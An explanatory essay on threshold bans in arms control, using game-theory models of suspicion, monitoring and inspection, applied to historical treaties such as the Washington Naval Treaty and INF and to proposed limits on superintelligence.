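# Why bans on strategically valuable capabilities invite fear of cheating, and how long such bans last

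## What a threshold ban is and why expected cheating matters

A threshold ban is an agreement or pledge not to exceed a stated level of capability, but it allows activity below that level. Naval powers accepted such limits on battleships between the world wars, and governments argued over one for the atomic bomb in 1946. Most states have since renounced biological weapons while keeping the right to do defensive research on the same germs. The newer candidates are mirror bacteria (microbes that scientists might one day build from mirror images of life's usual molecules) and advanced AI. Some AI developers have pledged to stop at dangerous capabilities, and campaigners have called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at virtually all economically relevant work.

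A threshold ban can fail even when every party would rather keep it. If the forbidden capability would give its first owner a large advantage, each party has to judge whether another is about to acquire it. A party that expects cheating may cross the threshold itself, prepare to cross it, or attack.

A single violation of other arms agreements usually gains the cheater less. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth sort agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, permitted nuclear weapons but capped their numbers. One missile over a cap breaks the treaty but changes little. Rules on use, like the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare, can let states keep the weapon. A violation then happens on the battlefield,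 where the victim notices it and can often respond with the same weapon. Under a threshold ban, the violation may happen in a laboratory, long before outsiders see any effect. By the time they do, the party that complied may have nothing to respond with.

A party crosses the threshold when it acquires the forbidden capability, openly or in secret. The capability's strategic value is the advantage over rivals that a party expects from crossing, plus the loss it expects if only a rival crosses. A breakout is a fast move from a permitted position to the forbidden capability. Warning time is the time between when a breakout is detected and when it gives the party breaking out a usable advantage.

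### Hope of gain and fear of being left behind

A party may cross the threshold because it hopes to dominate, or because it fears being the only one that did not. The second motive can arise even when no party has bad intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which explains that what one state does to protect itself often makes others less secure. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and isolate any colony, whatever Britain intended. Jervis adds that leaders who sincerely support the status quo cannot bind their successors, so good faith today does not guarantee good faith later.

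If one party to a threshold ban keeps its laboratories ready in case the other cheats, its precautions look to the other much like preparations to cheat.

### The four outcomes

In a 1903 memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, W. G. Nicholson considered what would happen if Britain or Russia built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing. On balance, he favoured building. Jervis, who quotes the memorandum, points out that Nicholson never mentioned the case in which neither side built, which strongly biased the analysis.

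Suppose a party values mutual restraint at 10, crossing the threshold alone at 8, both parties crossing at 4, and being left behind at 0. Let *p* be its own estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating. Holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, and crossing is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3. If *p* is higher, the party will cross even though it likes mutual restraint best.

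A party loses 2 by crossing when its rival is honest (10 − 8) and 4 by holding back when its rival cheats (4 − 0). The limit is the first loss divided by the sum of both, which is 2/6, or 1/3. If being left behind counts as −10 instead of 0, the second loss grows from 4 to 14 and the limit falls to 2/16, or 1/8. A party that would have held back at a 30% chance of cheating will now cross at 15%, even though crossing alone is still worth 8. If crossing alone is instead worth 11, restraint fails at any level of suspicion, including none.

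| | Mutual restraint | Crossing alone | Both cross | Left behind | The party crosses if it puts the chance of cheating above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Being left behind is worse | 10 | 8 | 4 | −10 | 1/8 |
| Crossing alone pays more | 10 | 11 | 4 | 0 | No limit: it crosses in any case |

Both the starting values and those with the heavier loss describe a trust dilemma, in which each party prefers mutual restraint but will cross if it thinks the other is likely to. This is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who will eat well if they all stay at their posts but may each chase a rabbit if they doubt the others. When crossing alone is worth 11, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party then does better by crossing whatever its rival does, even though both get 4 if they both cross and 10 if they both hold back.

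Jervis thinks the harm a state would suffer from being left behind drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. American advisers disagreed about how great this harm would be when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two sides could have agreed on the odds of a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still reached opposite conclusions.

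The remedy depends on which of the two games the parties are in. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, good information can be enough, because a party that can see its rival holding back has no reason to cross the threshold, but in a prisoner's dilemma reassurance doesn't help and someone has to change the payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a paper on competition between AI companies, states that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of those that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis acknowledges that a prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt when the parties expect to play it repeatedly, since each can punish the other next time. This is less likely to work if crossing first brings an advantage so large that the loser never gets a chance to punish it.

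Whether a race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma is disputed. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is, because even the winner would risk war, loss of control over the system and a collapse of democratic checks at home. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for crossing alone, 1 for both crossing and 0 for being left behind. With those payoffs, a party would keep to the ban unless it put the chance of cheating above 8/9. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, since mutual restraint is so much better than a race. But the size of that gap does not by itself determine how much suspicion a ban can tolerate. In the worked example above, the gap was 6 points in both cases, yet the tolerable chance of cheating fell from 1/3 to 1/8. Much of the tolerance in Katzke and Futerman's example comes from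 treating a race as nearly as bad as being left behind (1 against 0). A government that believes superintelligence would be militarily decisive may well disagree.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, let the answer vary with the stakes. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which ruins both. The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. Their formulas, worked through for evenly matched states with little technological uncertainty, give these results:

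- If the winner takes everything, each state races even against a pausing rival unless losing control would cost at least about 1.6 times what a safe victory is worth. From there up to about 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause, which is a trust dilemma. Beyond that, each pauses regardless.
- If the winner's advantage is 0.7, the two figures drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The 15% is an assumption based on expert surveys, and each state chooses only once, so the direction of the change deserves more confidence than the figures. That direction matches the simple game, in which restraint becomes harder as strategic value rises.

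### What a threshold adds

Jervis recommends breaking a large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can check on the other as it goes and neither loses much if the other cheats. This approach suits a cap on numbers but may not suit a threshold ban, because crossing the threshold can bring a sudden large advantage, and one undetected violation may then be enough to gain all of it.

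How bad that is depends on warning time. When a party can survive being cheated, Jervis observes, it no longer has to choose in the dark and can wait to see what the other does. Long warning time therefore works like a better payoff for being left behind, and it raises the level of suspicion that a ban can bear. Inspection can lengthen it, at a price. Inspections good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected party, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. (Formal models of suspicion and monitoring work out when parties will accept that price.)

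Lawful work just below a threshold often uses the same people, equipment and materials as preparation to cross it, so a party that is complying can look as if it is cheating. Software is an extreme case. As CNAS notes, a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one, and a state could update the code after inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build missiles or enrichment plants. One remedy is to set the threshold lower, at something visible, though this also forbids some harmless things. Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, even though the real worry was nuclear warheads, because a ban on arming the missiles with them would have been harder to verify.

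Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that complete bans, which draw a clear line, have generally held better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. A threshold can also draw a clear line, provided each party can tell from outside whether another has crossed it.

### Three responses to suspicion

A party that suspects its rival has crossed the threshold, or is about to, may match it by crossing or preparing to cross. This is the response in the worked example.

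A more cautious option is to hedge, which means staying below the threshold while keeping the means to cross it quickly. Jervis explains that each side would give up its power to defect if the others gave up theirs, but is better off keeping it until they do. A hedge may be legal, but it shortens the time a breakout would take, which gives the rival a reason to hedge too.

Preventive action means sanctions, sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival before it crosses the threshold. In the case of superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman describe how a nuclear-armed rival that saw an American project as a threat to its existence might strike data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. It would have to strike before the project was finished, because afterwards the United States would already have the advantage. A state that acts this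 early has incomplete evidence and may be acting against a party that never meant to cross the threshold.

### The record for weapons of high military value

Surveys of past arms control mostly support the pessimistic view. Lamberth and Scharre weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness" and conclude that control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Their main example is that states have kept nuclear weapons but largely given up chemical weapons, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to military value.

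In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof reached a similar result using cases from crossbows to blinding lasers. She lists eight traits that seem to help a ban succeed, including narrow drafting, public concern and the commitment of the states that matter. In most of the failures, the weapon was extremely effective and nothing else at the time could do the same job. CNAS reads her as ranking effectiveness first, though she declines to weigh the factors against one another.

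These findings apply only loosely to threshold bans. The surveys pool bans on possession with rules on use, and Crootof counts a ban as successful if states enacted it and it limited the weapon's use, which is little evidence about secret acquisition. A weapon's military value is also harder to judge when states sign a ban than it is afterwards. States were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons but much less willing once the aeroplane existed, so a capability's strategic value can rise after states have agreed to ban it.

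Chemical weapons don't easily fit the simple rule that useful weapons escape control. Gas has proved useful in combat, yet Crootof counts the ban on chemical weapons among the more effective in force. Lamberth and Scharre attribute much of such restraint to reciprocity, citing James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Fear of retaliation in kind can keep a weapon off the battlefield as long as the other side still has the means to retaliate. Two parties that both honour a threshold ban have given up those means. The nearest substitute is a hedge, but a hedge also makes a rival suspect a breakout.

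## How models explain the collapse of bans through suspicion

A party judging whether its rival will cross a threshold usually knows its own motives much better than its rival's. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that this ignorance can destroy mutual restraint even when nearly every party prefers it. A small chance that the rival would arm regardless of what others did is enough to cause this.

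### How a few determined states can make everyone arm

In their model, two states decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each state's payoff depends on its own choice and its rival's:

| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −*c* | µ − *c* |
| **Hold back** | −*d* | 0 |

Here *c* is the cost of building, µ is the gain from being the only one to build, and *d* is the loss from being left behind. The cost reflects a leader's preferences as well as money, so it is high for a leader who would rather spend on fighting poverty and low for one who enjoys the prestige of a new weapon. Each state knows its own cost but only the probabilities of its rival's possible costs.

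A state whose cost is below µ will build whatever its rival does. Every other state would most prefer that neither side build, but if it thinks its rival will build with probability *p*, it will build when its cost is below (1 − *p*)µ + *pd*.

Suppose the cost of building ranges evenly across states from 0 to 10, the gain from building alone is 0.5 and the loss from being left behind is 8. The 5% of states with costs below 0.5 build regardless of what others do. Every state knows it has a 5% chance of facing one of them, which makes building worthwhile for any state with a cost below 0.875 and raises the share that builds to 8.75%. The other states can work this out too, and the greater risk leads some with slightly higher costs to build. Each increase is three-quarters as large as the last, so the share that builds rises to 5 + 3.75 + 2.81 + … = 20%.

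The process stops at a cut-off cost, *c**, where a state is indifferent between building and holding back if it expects every state with a lower cost to build:

*c** = 0.5 + (*c**/10)(*d* − 0.5)

A heavier loss from being left behind makes each round of suspicion larger:

| Loss from being left behind (*d*) | States that build regardless | Each extra percentage point of builders adds a further | States that build in the end |
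|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 0.75 points | 20% |
| 9.5 | 5% | 0.90 points | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.95 points | 100% |

The last half-point of loss doubles the share that builds. At *d* = 10, cutting the gain from building alone doesn't help much either. If µ falls to 0.1, only 1% of states build regardless, but the chain still runs until everyone builds. (Baliga and Sjöström themselves assume that *d* is higher than any possible cost, so that even the most reluctant state would build if it were certain that its rival would. The rows for 8 and 9.5 relax that assumption.)

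Baliga and Sjöström state the general condition for a complete collapse as *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the chance that a state's cost is below *c* and *d* is the loss from being left behind. At every cost, there must be enough states with lower costs to frighten a state with that cost into building. If low costs are rare, the fear may not spread to every state. Suppose the chance of a cost below *c* is (*c*/10)² instead of *c*/10. Even if *d* is 12, there is then a stable outcome in which only about 0.3% of states build. An outcome in which every state builds is still possible, because each would build if it were sure its rival would.

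The result therefore depends on there being many kinds of state between the peaceful and the aggressive. Andrew Kydd's earlier model had only "greedy" states and "security seekers". As long as greedy states were rare, security seekers had no reason to arm, and without intermediate states no chain could start. The result also depends on both sides being very unsure. Baliga and Sjöström show that the chain cannot run if one side's motives are public knowledge, or if each side can closely estimate the other's cost of arming. Evidence about what a rival wants can therefore help sustain a ban, as can evidence about what it is doing.

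Jervis attributed arms spirals partly to leaders who did not understand them, but the leaders in this model build arms even though they understand their situation perfectly.

Baliga and Sjöström leave out several things that matter for a threshold ban. Their states choose once, with no chance to inspect, respond or punish. They also treat each state as a single person, although they suggest that extremists on both sides might stir up trouble to keep the rivalry going. And they mainly consider cases where a state gains little from being the only one to build. Their later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), found that fear of an aggressive rival makes a state more aggressive only if it would lose little from conflict and gain a large advantage by moving first. Otherwise the same fear makes it more likely to back down.

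### What talks can achieve

A state that promises not to build may be lying. Every state wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, and can send a peaceful message without penalty, so the message seems to prove nothing. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that the obvious arrangement, in which states with low building costs are supposed to send an aggressive message and the rest a peaceful one, leads to an arms race with certainty.

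They found a stranger arrangement that works. States with very low costs send a peaceful message, and so do the great majority, whose costs are higher. Only a group in between, which Baliga and Sjöström call "fairly tough", sends an aggressive one. What happens next depends on the pair of messages:

- If both messages are aggressive, neither state builds.
- If one is aggressive and the other peaceful, both build.
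- If both are peaceful, ordinary states hold back and very tough ones build.

A fairly tough state cares most about making the same choice as its rival. It would hold back if it were sure that the rival would too, but it is too worried about being left behind to take that risk. It gains from sending an aggressive message because it then knows what the rival will do. A very tough state just wants an unarmed rival, so it pretends to be peaceful. Ordinary states send peaceful messages because an aggressive one would usually start an arms race.

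Once the fairly tough states have identified themselves, the states that sent peaceful messages have a gap in their range of costs, which stops suspicion from spreading further. If the gain from building while the other side doesn't is small enough, talks reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

However, an ordinary state will occasionally trust a very tough one and be left behind. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no system of talks can both prevent an arms race that would otherwise be certain and eliminate this risk, because a very tough state never has a reason to reveal itself. One of their examples is Hitler's 1935 naval accord with Britain, which he never intended to keep. They also identify a second, worse arrangement, in which mutual restraint survives only about half the time. Talks have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would build even if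 its rival did not.

### How much monitoring a ban needs

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret arming cannot by itself explain why states make so few arms control agreements. A state that wants to prove its good faith can let its rival monitor it closely enough to catch any cheating at once, so the rival would not need to trust it. They therefore ask why states so often refuse monitoring.

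Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, the watching state offers a settlement of whatever the two dispute. The other state accepts or rejects it, and can then work on a weapon in secret. In a deal, the potential cheat gives up this work in return for a more generous settlement. If the watching state must rely on its own intelligence, with no inspections, a deal is possible when

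δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

The terms have the following meanings:

- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the watching state detects work that has not yet succeeded.
- *k* is the cost of a period's work.
- *W* is what the cheat can expect to gain, through war or the threat of it, once it has the weapon. *V* is what it can expect if its rival catches it first and the deal collapses. The difference, *W* − *V*, is the temptation to cheat.
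- *S* is the surplus from the deal, meaning how much better off the two states are together than they would be if it collapsed. It is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward, and so the most that it can take away.
- δ is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right-hand side is the gain a state expects from cheating for one period. The watching state learns of the cheating either by noticing it or after it succeeds, since a newly armed state will want to use its new bargaining power.

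Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, *k* is 0.1 and *S* is 1. If the temptation is 3, a period of cheating has an expected profit of −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 3, or 0.44. The expected penalty is 0.18 + 0.72τ, where τ is the chance of detection per period, so the watching state needs a τ of about 36% to deter cheating. If the temptation is 5, the expected profit rises to 0.80 and the required τ to about 86%.

| Temptation (*W* − *V*) | Chance that a period's work succeeds (λ) | Surplus (*S*) | Detection chance needed per period |
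|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97% |

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3, which represents a faster breakout, nearly doubles the chance of detection that the deal requires. A state with an advanced nuclear industry therefore needs closer monitoring than one without, even if both have the same intentions.

#### Why zero is harder to monitor than one hundred

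Coe and Vaynman use the same reasoning to compare low and high limits on weapons. A technically proficient state that has agreed to own no nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than one that has agreed to own a hundred, because a few illegal weapons would transform the first state's position but hardly change the second's. In the example above, deterring a state with a temptation of 5 takes an 86% chance of detecting unfinished work. If the temptation is below about 1.6, the penalty after success is enough to deter cheating even if unfinished work is never detected.

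*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft on technology races, compares how naval fleets and nuclear programs gain value. Another ship matters much less when two navies have a hundred ships each than when they have one each. A first nuclear weapon is worth very little even when it is almost finished, and nearly all the gain comes when the last breakthrough succeeds.

A limit of zero has an advantage for inspectors, because a single weapon proves a violation, whereas under a cap of a hundred they have to count. In the model's terms, this advantage may raise τ, while the stronger temptation to cheat raises the τ that the parties need. Which effect is larger depends on how easily a state can hide one weapon.

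#### Detection without a response

In Coe and Vaynman's condition, the detection chance appears only multiplied by *S*, so even certain detection adds nothing to the penalty if the watching state can take nothing away. If it can take away half as much as before, the detection chance needed at a temptation of 3 rises from 36% to 97%. With a slightly smaller penalty, even certain detection is not enough.

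The American strategist Fred Iklé had argued in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that detection without a response deters nobody, because a potential violator cares about what will happen to it afterwards. Coe and Vaynman count sanctions, limited strikes, invasion and counter-arming as possible responses, all of which burden the state that uses them. In their model, a threat is credible only if the watching state would prefer to carry it out when the time came. Under a threshold ban, that preference depends on warning time, since most of these responses are more dangerous against a finished weapon than against a half-built one.

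#### Why perfect monitoring could always support a deal

Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Suppose a state could build a decisive weapon quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. The rival would be just as vulnerable without a deal, because the state would then arm anyway. If the rival learns of any cheating immediately, signing leaves it no worse off. While the deal holds, both sides save the cost of arming and of responding.

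The numbers above seem to contradict this, since with *S* held at 1, even certain detection fails once the temptation passes about 5.6. But in the full model, the surplus depends on how much the two states would lose without a deal. Coe and Vaynman also assume that each period is short, while the cheat in the example has a one in five chance of finishing before anyone can notice. If the period is a tenth as long, with λ at 0.02, *k* at 0.01 and δ at 0.99, a temptation of 6 requires a detection chance of only about 9% per period, or roughly 60% over the original period. This is enough, even though certain detection was not with the longer period, because the watching state can now learn of the work before it is finished.

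The argument is weak for threshold bans because it assumes that a state that complies can respond to cheating as well as if it had never signed. A party that has closed its laboratories and let its specialists go may take much longer to respond, and could end up worse off for having complied. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to let both sides arm and get similar results, but each side's chance of success still doesn't depend on how long it has abstained.

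Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never produces a false alarm. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished despite complying. This could matter a great deal where lawful work just below a threshold looks like preparation to cross it.

### Why states refuse to be watched

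Coe and Vaynman use the transparency–security trade-off to explain why states would reject a deal even if monitoring could always support it. Inspectors who check a military base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the base. They may recruit spies or discover how weak the other forces there are.

An inspected state therefore needs to be sure that its rival won't exploit what the inspectors learn. A deal with inspections can hold only if each side gets at least as much from it as it could get by breaking it. The inspecting state could attack or arm with the help of what its inspectors have found, and the inspected state could expel the inspectors and start to arm. If what the two sides could get in these ways adds up to more than peace is worth, no settlement can satisfy both.

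Monitoring therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Suppose inspections become too dangerous for the inspected state once the chance of detection exceeds 60%. In the numerical example, a deal is then possible at a temptation of 3, which requires a 36% chance of detection, but not at a temptation of 5, which requires 86%. In Coe and Vaynman's account, a ban on a capability of high strategic value can still be possible, but it requires closer inspection, which may be too dangerous for the inspected state.

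The severity of the trade-off depends on what the ban covers. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons by visiting reactors and enrichment plants, which are usually large and few. They might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning existing fissile material into weapons, because that work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing. The trade-off also varies by state, since inspections expose fewer secrets in a country where the press already reports on the armed forces and civilian firms own the relevant plants.

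Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro had earlier traced preventive war to uncertainty about whether a rival was arming. Coe and Vaynman add that this uncertainty persists only because the watching state cannot promise not to misuse what inspections would reveal. They apply the argument to Iraq's dealings with inspectors before 2003 and to arms talks between the world wars, but draw their closest comparisons from the Cold War.

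### Two comparisons from the Cold War

In a 1951 report on disarmament proposals, the CIA warned that more frequent and thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, even though they were the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the two superpowers' long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials also privately disliked the inspections, because inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads. Without inspections, though, the officials could not have told whether the Soviet Union was complying.

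By the time of the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites that could photograph missile silos. This better intelligence allowed a deal, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections. Satellites could count launchers reliably but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators switched from limiting missiles to limiting silos and submarines.

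This comparison fits the model, but it does not isolate the effect of satellites. As Coe and Vaynman mention, the Soviet Union had fewer weapons than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. That would have been a good reason to refuse even if the inspections had been harmless.

The other comparison is between two rounds of negotiations on land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles moved on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not track them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American experts who usually supported arms control also began to worry about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". Critics within the government called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors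 could have asked to see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators proposed permanent monitoring of just one missile factory on each side. The Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages but different second stages. Engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage as a missile left the factory, without opening the container or revealing more about the permitted missile. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated the whole class of land-based intermediate-range missiles.

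Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. In August 1986 the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe. Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. According to Coe and Vaynman, these leaders had concluded that inspections would embarrass the armed forces but would not much affect the balance of power.

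That episode supports the claim that Soviet leaders thought in terms of the trade-off, but it also shows how hard the trade-off is to measure. Akhromeyev and the politicians disagreed over whether the same weakness was a military secret or an embarrassment, and an outside observer could not have predicted which view would win. Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West might also have made inspections look less dangerous. If so, the perceived trade-off was partly a result of politics. The scanner is better evidence because it reduced what inspectors could learn, regardless of what anyone thought of them.

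Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations of the INF Treaty. The treaty set a limit of zero, but a few hidden missiles would not have been decisive because both sides kept many other nuclear weapons. The temptation to cheat depends on what a party lacks without the banned item, so a ban on one class of weapon can resemble a cap.

### What makes cheating hard to see

The INF scanner worked because a forbidden missile had different dimensions from a permitted one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how often technology allows such a distinction. They point out that nearly every military technology also has civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why arms control fails for some technologies and not others. They compare technologies on two measures.

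Vaynman and Volpe define distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends partly on physical appearance. A warship looks different from a cargo ship, but a dangerous microbe may look the same whatever its owner intends. They also consider whether military and civilian versions come from the same production process, how quickly a civilian version can become a military one, and whether states deploy the two differently. In the 1970s, for example, American and Soviet space rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges.

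Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Long-range rockets have few uses, so inspecting them reveals little else. Ships have many uses, so inspecting a shipyard to verify a limit on battleships would also expose other military and commercial vessels. Low distinguishability means that a deal needs more monitoring, which reveals more when integration is high.

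Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era, and found four patterns:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Aircraft and naval vessels: deals rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals need intrusive inspections, which states can accept | Drones, cyber weapons and space capabilities: almost no deals |

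The bottom right-hand cell is called the "dead zone". The superpowers' attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War fell into this cell and failed, because even a net for clearing debris looks much like a weapon for taking down satellites.

The nuclear case suggests that even a technology of high military value can be limited if inspectors can do their work without exposing too much else. But Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies with all else equal, deliberately setting aside power, domestic politics and enforcement problems, and they do not try to measure how much a state would gain from cheating. Two technologies with the same ratings may need very different levels of monitoring if one offers a minor advantage and the other a decisive one. The ratings also come from their own case studies and are only high or low on each measure, which hides differences between technologies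 rated the same.

Their measure of distinguishability also compares military uses with civilian ones, while a threshold ban separates permitted work from forbidden work. These two distinctions may not match. If a ban allows defensive military research, for instance, inspectors who know that a laboratory is military still have to work out whether its research is defensive.

### Trading technology for restraint

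Coe and Vaynman's condition is easier to meet if the deal is worth more to the party that might cheat. Paying that party to hold back would make the deal worth more, but Stafford and Trager argue that money often won't work between rivals in a technology race. If the leader makes one large payment, the laggard can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat and it has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse the deal from the start.

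They propose that the leader instead share some of its technology in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue the most dangerous kind. The shared knowledge helps the laggard keep up, so it can credibly threaten to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. This gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. Sharing also keeps the two sides from duplicating each other's work and helps the laggard avoid mistakes the leader has already made.

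In Stafford and Trager's model, two parties race towards transformative AI, which benefits whoever reaches it first and harms the other. The leader can offer to share knowledge if the laggard drops out, but whether this works depends on the gap between them. When minor advances along the way bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to drop out if the laggard is far enough behind. When minor advances are valuable and the stakes of coming first are also high, the leader will share only with a laggard that is close enough to be a danger. Under some conditions, a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large.

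Stafford and Trager begin with a version of their model in which each side sees everything the other does. They then show that sharing can still prevent a race when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. They do not say how to measure a unit of research in practice, but suggest that the leader might hand over everything it discovered before a certain date.

Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. They cite an estimate that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. They acknowledge that other causes helped keep the number low, including the protection that nuclear-armed states offer their allies, so this record doesn't show how much sharing civilian technology achieved by itself.

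The proposal has an important gap as a model for threshold bans, because it restrains the laggard but lets the leader continue. It is more like a treaty that lets existing nuclear powers keep their weapons than one that requires everyone to stop.

Sharing may also make cheating easier. Some critics of the non-proliferation treaty believe that civilian assistance helped to spread weapons technology. In the numerical version of Coe and Vaynman's condition, with a temptation of 3, if help raises the chance of a successful breakout from 0.2 to 0.3 per period, the detection chance that the parties need rises from 36% to 70%. If the shared technology also increases the surplus from 1 to 1.5, the required detection chance falls to about 32%. The leader would therefore like to share things that the laggard values but cannot use to cross the threshold. But knowledge that brings the laggard no closer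 to the threshold also does little to preserve its threat to race again, which was supposed to deter the leader from cheating.

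## Battleship limits and the clauses that allowed matching, 1922–1938

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed not to build battleships of more than 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 16 inches in calibre. This was a threshold ban, since smaller battleships remained legal. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The five countries stopped almost all battleship building for ten years, and a 1930 treaty extended the pause to the end of 1936.

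A battleship over the limit would have strengthened a fleet without deciding a war, so exceeding the limit had moderate strategic value. Building one would have taken years, which would have given other countries a long warning.

### Why navies could agree and armies could not

The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but never agreed on any. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily each side could watch the other without inspections. Shipyards usually built battleships in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. A French official doubted that anyone could lay a keel without the world knowing. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty expected them to notice a large one. The building pause must have made violations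 even easier to detect, because almost any new battleship keel would have been one.

Soldiers and aircraft were much harder to count. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and British officials noted that France could also draft trained mechanics from civilian trades into its air force. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Limits on these forces would have needed inspectors. Governments knew inspection could work because Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that this supervision had succeeded.

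Britain refused to accept the same treatment. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials also worried that Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

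The Philippine example fits the transparency–security trade-off closely, since Japan might have used the information in an attack. The British example fits less well, because the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model is that the inspecting state will attack or arm, whereas Britain was hiding weakness from a friendly country that depended on it. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against Germany, and British ministers feared that inspections would show France how little the promise was worth. Both cases support the broader claim that governments refused inspections to protect military secrets.

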